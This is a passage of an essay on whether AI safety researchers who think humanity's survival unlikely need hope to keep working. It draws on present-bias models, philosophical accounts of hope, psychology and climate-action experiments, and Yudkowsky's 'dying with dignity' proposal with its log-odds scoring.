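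The evidence about lives is also shakier than the evidence about birds. In an influential 1997 study, researchers argued that each additional death makes less of an impression the more deaths there already are. But a team led by Ziano repeated the study's first experiment three times in 2021 and found the opposite effect each time, according to FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. Brain scans offer some support for the original idea. Dan Campbell-Meiklejohn and Jo Cutler scanned British volunteers as they read 200 headlines about real events, and found surprisingly muted responses to large numbers of lives at risk, according to UK Fundraising's *Brain study reveals what limits our compassion for large-scale and overseas crises*.

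In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, the psychologist Paul Slovic describes the statistics of genocide as "human beings with the tears dried off", which stir no feeling and so don't move people to act. He recommends moral argument, and laws and institutions that enforce a response, rather than trying to make people feel more. Moral argument can work, at least for small acts. *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020) reports a preregistered experiment in which a philosophical argument could persuade people to give to charity. Its effect didn't differ significantly from that of an emotional appeal with a picture of one child. The argument was based on Peter Singer's comparison between people in distant poverty and a child drowning in a shallow pond. But Singer's rescuer is sure to save the child if he wades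 in, and a donation takes a minute. An AI safety researcher needs an argument that still moves her after five years of work, when she will probably have saved nobody.

### Planning to work tomorrow

Someone who fully feels the stakes may still put the work off. In the simplest model of present bias, a person gives full weight to whatever happens now and multiplies the value of everything later by a number below one. Laibson (2018) sets this number at one half to show that the person's preferences for tomorrow change when tomorrow arrives, even if they have learned nothing new.

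*Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, by the economists Bénabou and Tirole, applies present bias, the tendency to give the present extra weight, to projects that may fail. Suppose a day's effort causes a researcher 10 units of discomfort. Success would be worth 10,000 units, but only much later, and the day's effort adds 0.002 to its probability. The expected benefit is 20 units, twice the discomfort, so she should work. But if she gives everything in the future a weight of 0.4, that benefit counts as only 8 units when she decides, and she may not work even though she accepts the calculation.

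| | Cost of the effort | Benefit | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10 | 20 | Should work |
| Today, thinking about tomorrow | 4 | 8 | Plans to work |
| When tomorrow comes | 10 | 8 | Puts it off |
| The same, with an immediate reward of 3 for working | 10 | 8 + 3 = 11 | Works |

Someone who accepts the calculation may today discount both tomorrow's effort and its eventual benefit, so working tomorrow seems worthwhile. When tomorrow comes, she discounts only the benefit, so she may put the work off again. She can do this every day for a year while sincerely planning to start the next day.

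She plans to work whenever her effort adds more than 10/10,000, or 0.001, to the probability of success. She actually works only if it adds more than 10/(0.4 × 10,000), or 0.0025. When it adds an amount between these two, she agrees with the calculation but doesn't act on it. The weight of 0.4 is an example, and any weight below one leaves a gap. Ericson and Laibson caution that people can favour the present without reversing their plans. A researcher who rests today and never planned to work may just value rest more than the calculation assumes.

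One way for the researcher to overcome this is to believe that her effort adds more than 0.0025. Bénabou and Tirole think this is a large part of why people value self-confidence, which gets them to do things they would otherwise put off. Not knowing the true figure can also help. Suppose she thinks her effort is equally likely to add 0.002 or 0.004. The average is 0.003, so she works. If someone shows her that the true figure is 0.002, she stops, although that is still twice what would make the work worthwhile. The information leaves her worse off, which free information never does in classical decision theory.

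If the two possibilities are 0.0005 and 0.0055, the average is again 0.003 and she works. But this time, if the lower figure is right, the work isn't worth doing and she would benefit from learning that. If she protects her confidence by avoiding bad news, she will sometimes carry on with projects that aren't worth doing. Bénabou and Tirole cite psychologists who found that people with high self-esteem persevere better after a failure but also persist with tasks that can't be solved.

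People also can't simply choose to believe good news. Bénabou and Tirole assume that people can make themselves more likely to forget a disappointment, for example by dwelling on praise or avoiding reminders of the disappointment. But people who know they do this will trust their rosy memories less, including the accurate ones. Charles Darwin wrote down every fact that went against his general results, because he had noticed that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. A safety researcher has particular reason to do the same, since she also needs accurate probabilities to choose between projects and to notice when a safety technique doesn't work.

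Confidence can also reduce effort. Bénabou and Tirole show that when success is pass or fail, someone who rates her ability highly may be tempted to work less. Human survival is close to pass or fail, so a researcher who came to believe that it was nearly assured might reasonably conclude that she could do less. It therefore matters whether the encouraging belief is about humanity's chances or about how much her own work helps.

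The bottom row of the table shows how she could be motivated to work without any false beliefs. If working brings an immediate reward of 3, the total is 11 against 10, and she works while still believing that she adds only 0.002. Hope could be that reward. If thinking about a future in which people survive makes the experiment more satisfying to run, hope motivates her without changing her credences. However, the satisfaction has to depend on working. If she gets the same 3 units from picturing that future on the sofa, staying there is worth 3, while working is worth only 1 (11 minus 10).

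In the model, the immediate reward doesn't have to be hope. It could be daily pay, the company of colleagues, pleasure in the mathematics, or avoiding the embarrassment of having nothing to show at the weekly meeting. Most people with research jobs already have several of these rewards, which may be why many of them work without feeling especially hopeful. The model therefore predicts that hope will matter most to people who lack other immediate rewards, such as an independent researcher living on savings or an employee doing a dull but important task that nobody will notice.

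### Effort that feels wasted

In the present-bias model, the odds matter only through their effect on expected value. A certain benefit of 20 and a 0.002 chance of 10,000 have the same expected value, so if both arrive at the same time, the researcher puts off working for either. Calhoun thinks that low odds also discourage people directly because they make present effort seem wasted, as Rioux (2022) explains in *Hope as a Source of Grit*. If Calhoun is right, we should expect people to work harder for the certain 20 than for the 0.002 chance of 10,000, even when they agree that the two are worth the same.

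Calhoun writes about the hope of achieving something through one's own efforts, which she distinguishes from hoping for good weather. This kind of hope gives people a mostly unreflective sense of a future in which they succeed, which lets them act on the reasons that persuaded them to start. Philip Pettit has a related worry that people lose heart when they get bad news, though his remedy is a kind of resolve.

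On Calhoun's account, the researcher decides whether the project is worthwhile by considering how good success would be and how likely it is, and hope comes in only after she has decided. Calhoun thinks hope could influence the decision only by distorting the researcher's estimate of the odds. Her view therefore fits the claim that hope adds no reason to act.

Rioux raises two difficulties. First, it is unclear how a sense of the future can have definite content, such as that the project will succeed, without being a belief that it will. Second, what looks like this sense might just be a strong desire, as with the mental imagery that Bovens describes. The first difficulty is more serious for the researcher, who believes that humanity will probably not survive. If hope gives her the sense that it will, she is relying on this sense never to affect her considered judgement, for example when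 she decides whether a worrying result is a fluke.

She could reduce the risk by hoping for something smaller than humanity's survival, such as a clear answer from the experiment or a tool that other researchers use. She may believe that these are quite likely, and they could be enough to make her daily work feel worthwhile. This looks more attractive as the odds of survival fall. But experiments that give clear answers aren't always the ones that make survival more likely, and a researcher who chooses her work to feel successful may drift away from what she set out to do.

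Rioux also thinks Calhoun's view leaves something out. She imagines two novelists, Gabriel and Jules, who have each had six rejections, want success equally and agree about their chances. Jules gives up and Gabriel carries on, and it seems to her that both may be rational. If hope only helps people do what their deliberation has already settled, one of them must be making a mistake, which a defender of expected value will readily accept.

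### One customer at the chicken factory

The philosopher Andrew Chignell writes about people who expect their own contribution to make no difference. In *Hope and Despair at the Kantian Chicken Factory* (2020), he imagines a fast-food company that orders a million chickens a month and sells just under 20 million sandwiches, about 20 per chicken. If sales fall below 19.9 million, it orders 5,000 fewer chickens the next month. Otherwise it keeps its order the same and throws away or donates any leftovers. Monthly sales have stayed between 19.9 and 20 million for ten years.

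A customer who skips a sandwich will almost certainly save no chickens. The standard reply is to take the average. Every 100,000 skipped sandwiches save 5,000 chickens, so each skipped sandwich saves a twentieth of a chicken in expectation, which is the amount of chicken in the sandwich. Chignell objects that the average is misleading when sales have been steady and the suppliers, farmers and hatcheries have spare capacity to absorb small changes, because the real chance that one customer's choice saves any chickens is then much smaller than the average suggests.

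Similarly, a safety paper may change nothing because another team would have published the result a month later, or because no AI company acts on it.

One customer, whom Chignell calls Hope, believes that buying the sandwich is wrong even if it changes nothing, perhaps because it would make her complicit. The low chance of making a difference still discourages her, and her discouragement weakens her resolve to do what she believes is right. Chignell describes this combination of discouragement and weakened resolve as despair. He concludes that if she ought to refuse the sandwich but will probably give in unless she can hope to make a difference, then being able to hope has a serious moral advantage.

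Chignell adapts this argument from Kant's example of a righteous man who doesn't believe in God. The man does good without expecting any reward, but he sees honest people suffer and die like everyone else, until "one wide grave engulfs them all". Kant thought such a man must either give up his aim or accept that a moral author of the world exists. Chignell takes this as the psychological claim that even very good people can't keep going without some source of hope that justice will win in the end. He notes that Albert Camus considered the same predicament and rejected the conclusion.

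Chignell thinks hope differs from despair mainly in attention. As with Alan and Bess, the person who despairs dwells on how improbable the outcome is, while the one who hopes thinks of it as something that could happen. Hoping in this way gets harder as the odds get worse, so Chignell looks for further support. The customer might believe in a higher power that makes her efforts count. Or she might take it on faith that her own decision is strong evidence of what many others will decide, because the reasons that move her are reasons for them too. The second idea fits AI safety fairly well, since the field is small and many people in it have read the same arguments. If one of them keeps working, that is some evidence that people like her do too. But this evidence doesn't increase the effect of her own work, so it can't make up for a career with too little expected value.

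Unlike the customer's reasons, the researcher's depend on making a difference. The customer still has her reasons when she loses motivation, but if the researcher discovers that her work is useless, the calculation no longer favours it, and losing interest is good judgement. The researcher has Chignell's problem only if she still believes that her work is worth doing and can't shake the feeling that it is pointless. That is easy to imagine, because her chance of making the difference is negligible even though 800 expected lives are not.

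Chignell admits that his psychological claim is "anecdotal and conjectural". His only statistic is that about 5 percent of Americans say they are vegetarians, and around 65 percent of these admit to having eaten meat in the past 24 hours. Their resolve may have failed, or they may use the word "vegetarian" loosely, but the figure is not evidence that thoughts about making no difference contributed.

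### Whether expected value can recommend hope

A defender of expected value can accept all these explanations, because the calculation already includes any improvement that hope makes to the researcher's work. If hope would make her 5 percent more effective, it would add 40 lives to the 800, so she should hope.

This reply relies on a distinction that the philosopher Peter Railton made in the 1980s, between a standard of right action and a procedure for deciding what to do. Someone can believe that the right action is the one with the highest expected value without calculating before she acts, just as a driver who wants to arrive safely doesn't estimate the risk of every lane change. Calculating might even make the researcher do worse, because working out her contribution every morning would remind her that she will almost certainly save nobody. On Railton's view, she can live by habits and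 attachments that involve no calculation, provided that she would change them if she came to think they did more harm than good.

Critics who object that people can't live by the calculation have a point about expected value as a procedure for making decisions, but not as a standard for judging them. People who say they don't need hope because a small chance of an enormous good is reason enough often seem to mean both that the chance justifies their work and that thinking about it motivates them. They are entitled to the first claim, but the calculation can't establish the second, which depends on the person.

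If hope is justified in this way, it isn't redundant. Expected value also favours getting enough sleep, but a researcher who understands expected value still needs to sleep. Hope would be derivative, meaning that her reason for cultivating it comes entirely from the good her work does, but it would still do something the calculation can't do by itself.

The present-bias example shows a weakness in this reply. Suppose the researcher could do something today, such as joining a group or practising some exercise, that would make her hopeful enough to work tomorrow. Tomorrow's work has a net value of 20 − 10 = 10, so by expected value she should take this step if it requires less than 10 units of effort. But she gives tomorrow a weight of 0.4, so she will take it only if it requires less than 4. If it requires 5, she will agree that she ought to take it and put that off as well. Telling her that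 hope has a high expected value therefore helps only if becoming hopeful requires little enough effort today.

It is doubtful that people can hope for something simply because hoping would be useful. Chignell's account makes this look less difficult, because it treats hope as partly a matter of attention, and people have some control over what they attend to. A person's habit of attention, unlike a belief she has talked herself into, needn't collapse when she remembers why she adopted it. She can keep thinking about the chance of success while knowing that she does so because it helps her work.

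Hope would be valuable only for its effect on people's work, so it also has to be compared with other ways of getting that effect. A wish to act with dignity or a good manager might keep some people working just as well. If sharing an office supplies the missing 3 units more easily than learning to hope does, then sharing an office has the higher expected value.

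## What experiments show about hope and effort when the odds are poor

Psychologists have tested claims close to Chignell's conjecture that people can't keep going without hope. They ask people how hopeful they are about something unlikely, then look at how hard those people work for it or say they would work. This research has two common weaknesses. Hopeful people may differ from others in many ways besides hope, and people may not work as hard as they say they would.

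### Hope and optimism at long odds

Much of the psychological research on hope helps little here because it measures confidence. In C. R. Snyder's influential theory, hopeful people see ways to reach their goals and believe they can carry them out. A researcher who expects humanity to fail would score low on a measure based on this theory, however much she hoped in the ordinary sense.

Bury (2017), in *The Psychology of Hope*, took a simpler approach by asking people how hopeful and how optimistic they were and letting them decide what the words meant. He surveyed 109 supporters before four Australian football games, each between a weak team and a strong one. The 66 who supported the weak teams gave their side a 32 percent chance of winning on average, and rated their optimism at 3.0 and their hope at 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Supporters of the strong teams gave their side an 85 percent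 chance, and their optimism (6.0) and hope (6.3) were almost the same. Bury, Michael Wenzel and Lydia Woodyatt published this study in *Giving hope a sporting chance*, along with a survey of 79 voters before a state election. The voters thought their favourite local candidate had a 43 percent chance, and they too were more hopeful (4.5) than optimistic (3.5).

Optimism correlated strongly with the estimated chance of winning, at about 0.8 in both groups (1 would be a perfect match, and 0 no relationship). Hope correlated less strongly, at 0.49 and 0.42. So people without training in philosophy also separate hope from optimism, most clearly when they expect to lose.

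Bury also claims that when people care a lot about the outcome, their hope rises sharply as soon as success looks possible, levels off at middling odds and rises again as success becomes likely. The evidence for this is weaker. It depends on the bends in curves that he fitted to data from 66 supporters and 79 voters, and letting the curve vary with how much people cared did not improve the overall fit by a statistically significant amount in either group. In a later survey about climate change he found a similar curve, but it was the same whether people cared a lot or a little.

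None of this is about effort. A supporter in the stands is the kind of spectator Grace had in mind, because their hoping doesn't affect the score.

### Whether hopeful people try harder

Bury then compared hope with effort in six more groups. Two were Australians who answered online surveys about whether their country's actions would help slow climate change, and how willing they were to do things such as pay more for renewable energy or halve their driving and electricity use. Another two were first-year students who worked on up to 25 puzzles in a laboratory. The right answer was never among the options, and after each puzzle the students learned that they had got it wrong and could leave. The last two were PhD students, who said how hopeful they were of finishing on time and how actively they were working on their theses.

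| Participants | Measure of effort | Correlation with hope | Correlation with optimism | Correlation with caring about the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 150 Australians | Stated willingness to act on climate change | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 324 Australians | Stated willingness to act on climate change | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 92 students | Time spent on unsolvable puzzles | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
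| 213 students | Time spent on unsolvable puzzles | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 129 PhD students | Their own report of thesis work | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 418 PhD students | Their own report of thesis work | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Hope correlates fairly strongly with what people say they would do, but only weakly with what Bury observed them doing. A correlation of 0.18 means that hope accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in time spent. In the larger puzzle experiment, students worked for about ten minutes on average, and each extra point of hope was associated with 39 more seconds of work. The more hopeful students didn't attempt more puzzles.

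In all six groups, effort correlated more strongly with how much people cared about the outcome than with how hopeful they were. This is what we would expect if people work mainly because of what is at stake, as defenders of the expected-value argument say they do. But part of the difference may come from how Bury measured hope and caring. He used one question for hope and three to eight for caring, and averaging several answers reduces the random noise that weakens a correlation.

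To test the comparison between Alan and Bess, we would need people who differ only in hope. Bury's first climate survey comes closest. Among people who gave similar odds and cared to a similar degree, someone one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) higher in hope was about 0.3 standard deviations more willing to act. In *Against the odds*, Bury, Wenzel and Woodyatt (2019) argue from two studies that hope can motivate people when success looks unlikely. But in the second survey in Bury's thesis, the figure for hope was only 0.12, on the border of statistical significance, compared with 0.25 for believing that success was possible and 0.42 for caring about it. Wanting something and thinking it possible, which is all that hope requires on the standard account, predicted willingness better than feeling hopeful did. Bury suggests that some people may act out of duty whether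 they hope or not.

These surveys can't show that hope causes anything, because someone who has already decided to put solar panels on her roof may report more hope as a result of that decision. Bury designed the puzzle experiments to get around this problem. He told students, at random, that they had got 0, 20 or 80 percent right in a practice round, and tried to make some of them care more about doing well, first with a bigger prize and then by telling them that high scorers tend to have better careers. Students who heard that they had got nothing right still gave themselves a 33 percent chance of success in the first experiment and 25 percent in the second. Neither the bigger prize nor the talk of careers made students care more, so Bury again had only correlations to work with.

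It is also unclear whether staying longer was good, since the puzzles were unsolvable and a student who left early lost nothing. Bénabou and Tirole had the same worry about self-confidence.

The PhD students are the most like AI safety researchers, since they spend years on uncertain work. In the larger survey, hope predicted thesis work after Bury allowed for optimism and for support from supervisors and the university, while optimism did not. In the smaller survey, neither hope nor optimism predicted it. Even in the larger survey, an extra point of hope went with 0.14 points more thesis work, compared with 0.16 for an extra point of support from supervisors and 0.24 for support from the university. The odds weren't poor, either, since the average student in that survey thought she had a 71 percent chance of finishing on time.

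Bury also found that students further into their PhDs were less hopeful, though hope hardly fell among those who cared most about finishing on time. He concludes that hope lasts in people who are invested in a goal. But he surveyed each student only once and missed anyone who had already lost hope and quit. If there were many such people, hope would look more durable than it is.

### Picturing success

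The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has mostly found that people who often picture success work less hard. This is evidence against the idea that the fantasies and mental images that Martin and Bovens associate with hope strengthen a person's resolve.

Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, distinguished between expecting success and enjoying images of it. They asked 83 male students in Munich who were about to graduate how likely they were to find a suitable job, and how often they had pleasant and unpleasant thoughts about starting work. Two years later, the researchers reached 40 of the students. Those who had expected to find a job had received more offers and were earning more. Those whose thoughts had been mostly pleasant had sent out fewer applications, received fewer offers and were earning less. They found similar results among students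 who had a crush on someone, students facing an exam and patients recovering from hip surgery.

Expectations may have predicted success without causing it, because good students have reason to expect offers and also tend to get them. Ability explains the result for fantasies less easily, because pleasant thoughts were somewhat more common among students who expected to do well. However, Oettingen and Mayer subtracted the frequency of unpleasant thoughts from the frequency of pleasant ones, so a low score could mean that a student rarely daydreamed about success or that he worried a lot. Worry, rather than a lack of daydreams, may be why students with low scores applied for more jobs.

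Experiments can separate these possibilities. Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, told American students what to imagine and then measured how energetic they were:

- In the first experiment, 164 women imagined wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half of them went on to imagine how much everyone admired them, and the rest questioned whether the shoes were so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which rises when the body prepares for effort, fell by 1.7 points in the women who imagined admiration and rose by 0.2 in the others.
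- In the second, 50 students expected to enter an essay contest with a $200 prize. Those who imagined winning it rated their energy at 2.2 out of 5, and those who imagined things going badly rated theirs at 2.8.
- In the third, students imagined either an ideal week or simply the week ahead. Energy averaged 2.3 in the ideal-week group and 3.0 in the other. Of the 49 students, 40 came back a week later, and those who had imagined an ideal week said they had coped with it less well (5.7 compared with 6.6 out of 7).

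The third experiment matters most because its comparison group was not told to think negatively. So pleasant fantasies seem to lower energy, rather than just raise it less than worrying does. In a fourth experiment, with 80 students, energy fell further when the fantasy concerned a pressing need, such as a thirsty person's need for water. If that holds more widely, fantasies about humanity's survival might lower energy most in the people who most want it.

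These effects are uncertain, though. In the first experiment, the type of fantasy accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in the women's blood pressure changes. The differences in blood pressure, in energy before the essay and in how well the week went were all very close to the usual cutoff for statistical significance. Nobody observed the students at work, and a blood pressure reading taken minutes after a daydream about shoes is weak evidence about effort on a five-year research project.

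Bess's hope also differs from these fantasies. Kappes and Oettingen told students to imagine that everything would go really well, whereas Bess knows that the drug will probably fail. Oettingen and Mayer think that fantasies do harm by letting people enjoy success in advance and by hiding the obstacles, and someone who keeps the odds in mind may avoid both. They describe a 1981 experiment in which people solved anagrams after imagining that they would succeed or fail. Those who imagined success did better than those who imagined failure if they had first been asked for a forecast, and worse if they hadn't. An AI safety researcher who has estimated humanity's chances has made a forecast of a kind, so picturing success may be safer for her than for a daydreamer, but one old experiment with word puzzles is weak evidence for this.

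What people imagine also seems to affect how well they do. Oettingen and Mayer cite research in which students who rehearsed the tedious steps towards an A did better than students who pictured getting one. In another experiment, people who imagined throwing darts perfectly scored lower than people who imagined missing and correcting their aim. A researcher who wants to use her imagination to keep working would probably do better to picture tomorrow's experiment, including how it might go wrong, than a world in which humanity has survived.

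### Raising hope about the climate

Climate change resembles AI risk in that the stakes are huge, the outcome depends on many people, and one person can change it only slightly. Several teams have tried to make people more hopeful about climate change and then checked whether those people became more willing to act.

*Is hope good for motivating collective action* (van Zomeren, Pauls and Cohen-Chen, 2019) reports three experiments with 1,020 Americans. Some participants read that limiting warming to the 2 °C target was possible, and others read that it was nearly impossible. All of them then answered questions about their hope, their anger, what they believed they and others could achieve, and whether they intended to take actions such as joining a protest.

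| Participants | Hope after "possible" | Hope after "nearly impossible" | Effect on intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 288 (six-point scale) | 4.43 | 4.16 | Not significant |
| 238 (seven-point scale) | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not significant |
| 494 (seven-point scale) | 5.08 | 4.87 | Not significant |

Van Zomeren and colleagues conclude that hope helps people cope with their feelings about climate change without making them act. They write that hope rose across their experiments, but it did not rise measurably in the second, which they ran shortly after the United States announced it would leave the Paris climate agreement. They also didn't measure whether hopeful people felt better.

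A more serious difficulty is that the texts barely changed how hopeful people were. In the largest experiment, hope rose by about 0.19 standard deviations, and the correlation between hope and intentions was 0.27. Even if hope caused all of that correlation, the text would have raised intentions by only 0.19 × 0.27, or about 0.05 standard deviations. The researchers would have needed about 12,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small, and they had 494. So the experiments show that telling people success is possible does little to make them act, but they can't show that hope itself has little effect.

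Other attempts have had similar results. Bury cites experiments by Chadwick (2015) and by Hornsey and Fielding (2016) in which hopeful or optimistic messages about climate change raised hope but didn't lead people to do more about it. Van Zomeren and colleagues cite Hornsey and Fielding for the worry that optimistic messages may also make people complacent. Bury argues that optimistic messages also raise people's estimate of the odds, which removes the conditions in which hope is most useful. He recommends stressing that success is possible and important without suggesting that it is likely. The texts in van Zomeren's experiments took a similar approach, but they also had little effect.

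What people hope for may matter. *With a little help from my friends*, an article on social support and climate engagement, describes a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) in which hope was most reliably related to climate action when it was about taking action, rather than about climate change in general. The meta-analysis also suggests that short media messages may not be a good way to create this kind of hope. For an AI safety researcher, the comparable hope would be that she and her colleagues will do useful work, and she can have that hope even if she thinks humanity is unlikely to survive.

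*All Hearts and Minds on Deck*, a review that includes exploratory analyses of a representative survey of Americans, reads the climate research more optimistically and argues that hope motivates climate action by connecting the present with a better future. Like Bury's surveys, though, its survey evidence is limited because acting might produce the hope. For *Learning from young people engaged in climate activism*, Nairn (2019) interviewed a small number of New Zealanders aged 18 to 29 who belonged to climate groups. They felt both despair and hope, and named working together as a source of their hope. If they are right, a despairing person has reason to join in before feeling hopeful.

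### Anger, conviction and the sense of contributing

If people need hope to act, few other things should predict action as well as hope does. In the experiments by van Zomeren and colleagues, three other things predicted the intention to act much better. Hope correlated with that intention at 0.19, 0.21 and 0.27. Anger at those responsible for climate change correlated with it at 0.48, 0.47 and 0.50, and the conviction that climate change is a moral issue had almost the same correlations. Participative efficacy, the belief that one's own contribution makes at least some difference to what a group achieves, had correlations between 0.40 and 0.46.

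When van Zomeren and colleagues included all their predictors in one statistical model, anger and participative efficacy still predicted intentions in all three experiments. Hope predicted weaker intentions in the first experiment and had no significant relationship with them in the other two. This doesn't mean that hope discourages people, because hopeful people also tended to believe that their contribution mattered. The model compares people with the same belief about their contribution, so it leaves out any effect that hope has through that belief.

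No one running these experiments tried to make participants angry, so the figures for anger are correlations too. An angry person might sign up for a protest and be worn out a month later. Anger also needs a target. A safety researcher who blames reckless companies has one, but one who attributes the danger to ordinary competition between well-meaning people may not.

Participative efficacy is the most interesting of the three for the researcher because the expected-value argument already contains a similar belief. If she feels that her tiny contribution to the odds of survival makes a difference alongside others' contributions, she may have much of the motivation that people look for in hope. If she feels that it makes no difference, she is in the position of Chignell's discouraged customer. The surveys didn't collect numerical estimates of people's contributions, so they don't show how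 small a contribution can get before the sense of contributing disappears.

### Testing the claim on AI safety workers

The people in these studies were football supporters, voters, students, activists and members of the public. AI safety workers differ from them in ways that could matter. Many chose the work because of an argument about small probabilities, so they may be unusually good at acting on such arguments. They are also paid, unlike most climate protesters, and their estimates of the odds may change several times a year. Field's survey of AI experts covers their opinions about the risk, not what keeps them working. The readers who answered Akash's post did describe their own motivation, but people who had given up and left would have been less likely to reply.

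A useful study would ask people entering the field how likely humanity is to survive, how much their own work adds to that chance, how much they care, and whether their attitude is closer to hope, defiance or resignation. It would then follow them for several years, including those who leave. The important comparison would be between people who gave the same answers about the odds and their own contribution but had different attitudes. If the resigned ones worked as hard and stayed as long as the hopeful ones, it would be hard to argue that people in general need hope for this work. If the hopeful ones lasted longer than the resigned ones but no longer than the defiant ones, hope would be useful, but defiance could take its place.

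Researchers would have to interview people who leave, because leaving suggests a need for hope only if the person still thinks the work is worth doing.

To find out whether hope causes persistence, researchers would also have to change how hopeful people are without changing their estimates of the odds. Suppose a training programme raised hope by one standard deviation, about five times as much as the climate texts did, and this raised persistence by 0.2 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 800 people to detect that effect reliably, which is a large share of the small AI safety field.

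A cheaper method is to compare people with themselves. Each participant could report her hope, her estimate of the odds, and what she worked on every month. Researchers could check whether she gets more done after hopeful months than after gloomy ones when her estimate hasn't changed. Lasting differences between people, such as talent or a cheerful temperament, would not bias the comparison. Good results can also make people hopeful, so the analysis would have to allow for how well the work was already going.

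## Stances proposed in place of hope

Some of the most pessimistic people in AI safety agree that the expected-value calculation alone won't keep them working, but not all of them think they need hope. They have proposed other stances, meaning lasting emotional attitudes that can differ between people who agree about the odds. If any of these works as well as hope, at least some people can start and continue AI safety work without hope, as the motivation reading claims.

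### Dying with dignity

The best-known proposal is a LessWrong post that Yudkowsky published on 1 April 2022 as the supposed new strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He thought humanity's chance of survival was so low that people would struggle to stay motivated, because even doubling it would only take it "from 0% to 0%". He suggested that they aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

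Yudkowsky told readers not to set their hearts on survival, since they probably wouldn't get it, and proposed dignity as a goal they could achieve. He said that anyone who helps humanity die with one more point of dignity dies with a hundred points of their own. Some readers took the post for a joke because it appeared on April Fools' Day, but Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, explained that only the title and the last answer were jokes.

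So Yudkowsky, like his critics, thinks people need emotional motivation in addition to the expected-value calculation. Dignity points could provide the immediate reward missing from the present-bias example. The researcher earns them by working, not by imagining a good future, and she earns them whether or not humanity survives.

A reward motivates a safety researcher only if she can tell when she has earned it. A writer on the EA Forum pointed out that people try hard at video games in which they always die, because they can try to last longer than before. The writer acknowledged, though, that these players can see their progress. A researcher usually can't tell whether her paper made survival more likely, and the paper may even have reduced the chance. In practice she would have to reward herself for something she can see, such as reporting a disappointing result honestly.

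Yudkowsky also wanted to protect other people from desperate pessimists. Someone who needs to believe in a way out may decide that lying to donors, or something worse, is justified if it might save the world. He answered that such schemes don't save the world in real life, and that his ethics "aren't for sale at the price point of failure."

### Log-odds as a score

Yudkowsky measured dignity in log-odds of survival, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of survival to the chance of doom. In base 2, each doubling of this ratio adds one point of dignity, however low the ratio starts.

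A commenter noticed that following this score leads to strange choices about gambles. Suppose one policy would leave humanity with either a 0.1 percent or a 1 percent chance of survival, with equal probability, and a safer policy would guarantee a 0.5 percent chance. The gamble gives an overall chance of 0.55 percent, so with eight billion people alive, it saves four million more lives in expectation than the safer policy.

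| Policy | Chance of survival | Score in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Safer policy | 0.5% | −7.64 |
| Gamble, scored before anyone knows how it turned out | 0.55% | −7.50 |
| Gamble, averaging the scores of its two results | 0.1% or 1% | −8.30 |

The gamble beats the safer policy if the researcher scores its overall chance, but loses if she averages the scores of its two possible results. A sensible goal shouldn't rank the policies differently depending on which method she uses. Finding out how the gamble turned out would also lower her score by 0.8 points on average, even though it wouldn't change humanity's prospects. If she cared only about her score, she would prefer not to know, which is a bad preference for someone whose job includes finding out how dangerous AI systems are.

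Another flaw is that the scale goes down to minus infinity when survival is impossible. If a policy had one chance in a trillion of making survival strictly impossible, its average score would be minus infinity, and it would rank below any policy without that risk, however little the other policy achieved.

Yudkowsky replied that the probability of survival remains the long-term goal and that log-odds are a guide to short-term effort while the odds are very low. He compared this to betting, where a gambler who stakes everything on a 51 percent chance of doubling her money gains 2 percent on average. After ten such bets, her average gain is 22 percent, but she has only about a 1 in 840 chance of having any money left. A gambler who expects to bet again does better to stake part of her money each time and build up her winnings. Improvements in the odds of survival can build up too. Ten doublings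 raise the odds from 1:999 to slightly better than even. The last doubling adds 17 percentage points and the first only 0.1, but the last adds that much only because the other nine came before it.

The commenter objected that anyone who expected to keep improving the odds like this should already think survival likely. That seems right, because if the researcher still puts the odds of survival at 0.1 percent, she must think most of those doublings will never happen.

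The flaws in the score hardly matter for most of her decisions. Log-odds and probability rank two projects in the same order if both are certain to raise the odds. Even when the results are uncertain, they almost always give the same ranking if the effects are as small as one person's usually are. The gamble in the table is the kind of choice a government might face.

However, this agreement assumes that she has settled on one estimate of the odds. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that humanity's chance of survival is 0.1 percent, but thinks there is a 10 percent probability that it is 50 percent. One project would double the ratio of survival to doom only if the grim estimate is right, and a second would double it only if the hopeful one is. The first project earns 0.9 points on average and the second earns 0.1. Yet the first raises her overall estimate of survival by only 0.09 percentage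 points, while the second raises it by 1.67. If she chose by points, she could spend her career on the wrong project.

### Changing beliefs or changing goals

A LessWrong user condensed Yudkowsky's post into a summary that takes 80 seconds to read. It describes a person who cares about survival but thinks that nothing she can do has a decent chance of achieving it, so she lies in bed depressed or spends her salary from a big technology company on short-term pleasures. There are three remedies:

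- She can change her psychology, so that she does the most useful thing anyway. This would be ideal, but the summary's writer thinks people have rarely managed it.
- She can change her beliefs, by coming to think that something she can do makes survival likely. The writer calls this "hope".
- She can change her goal from survival to improving the log-odds of survival, as Yudkowsky recommends.

The writer prefers changing the goal because beliefs are connected. If a researcher convinces herself that her safety technique will work, she may also start to underestimate how dangerous the next model is and make bad decisions about it. Changing her goal should distort fewer of her decisions.

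This is a good argument against false beliefs, but most philosophers would call the second remedy optimism rather than hope. Bess, the cancer patient, hopes without misjudging her odds. Her kind of hope is a change in psychology, which the writer objects to only because it's hard. The writer also says that soldiers in a hopeless battle resolve to fight to the last breath instead of coming to believe in a miracle, but soldiers can do that and still hope for reinforcements.

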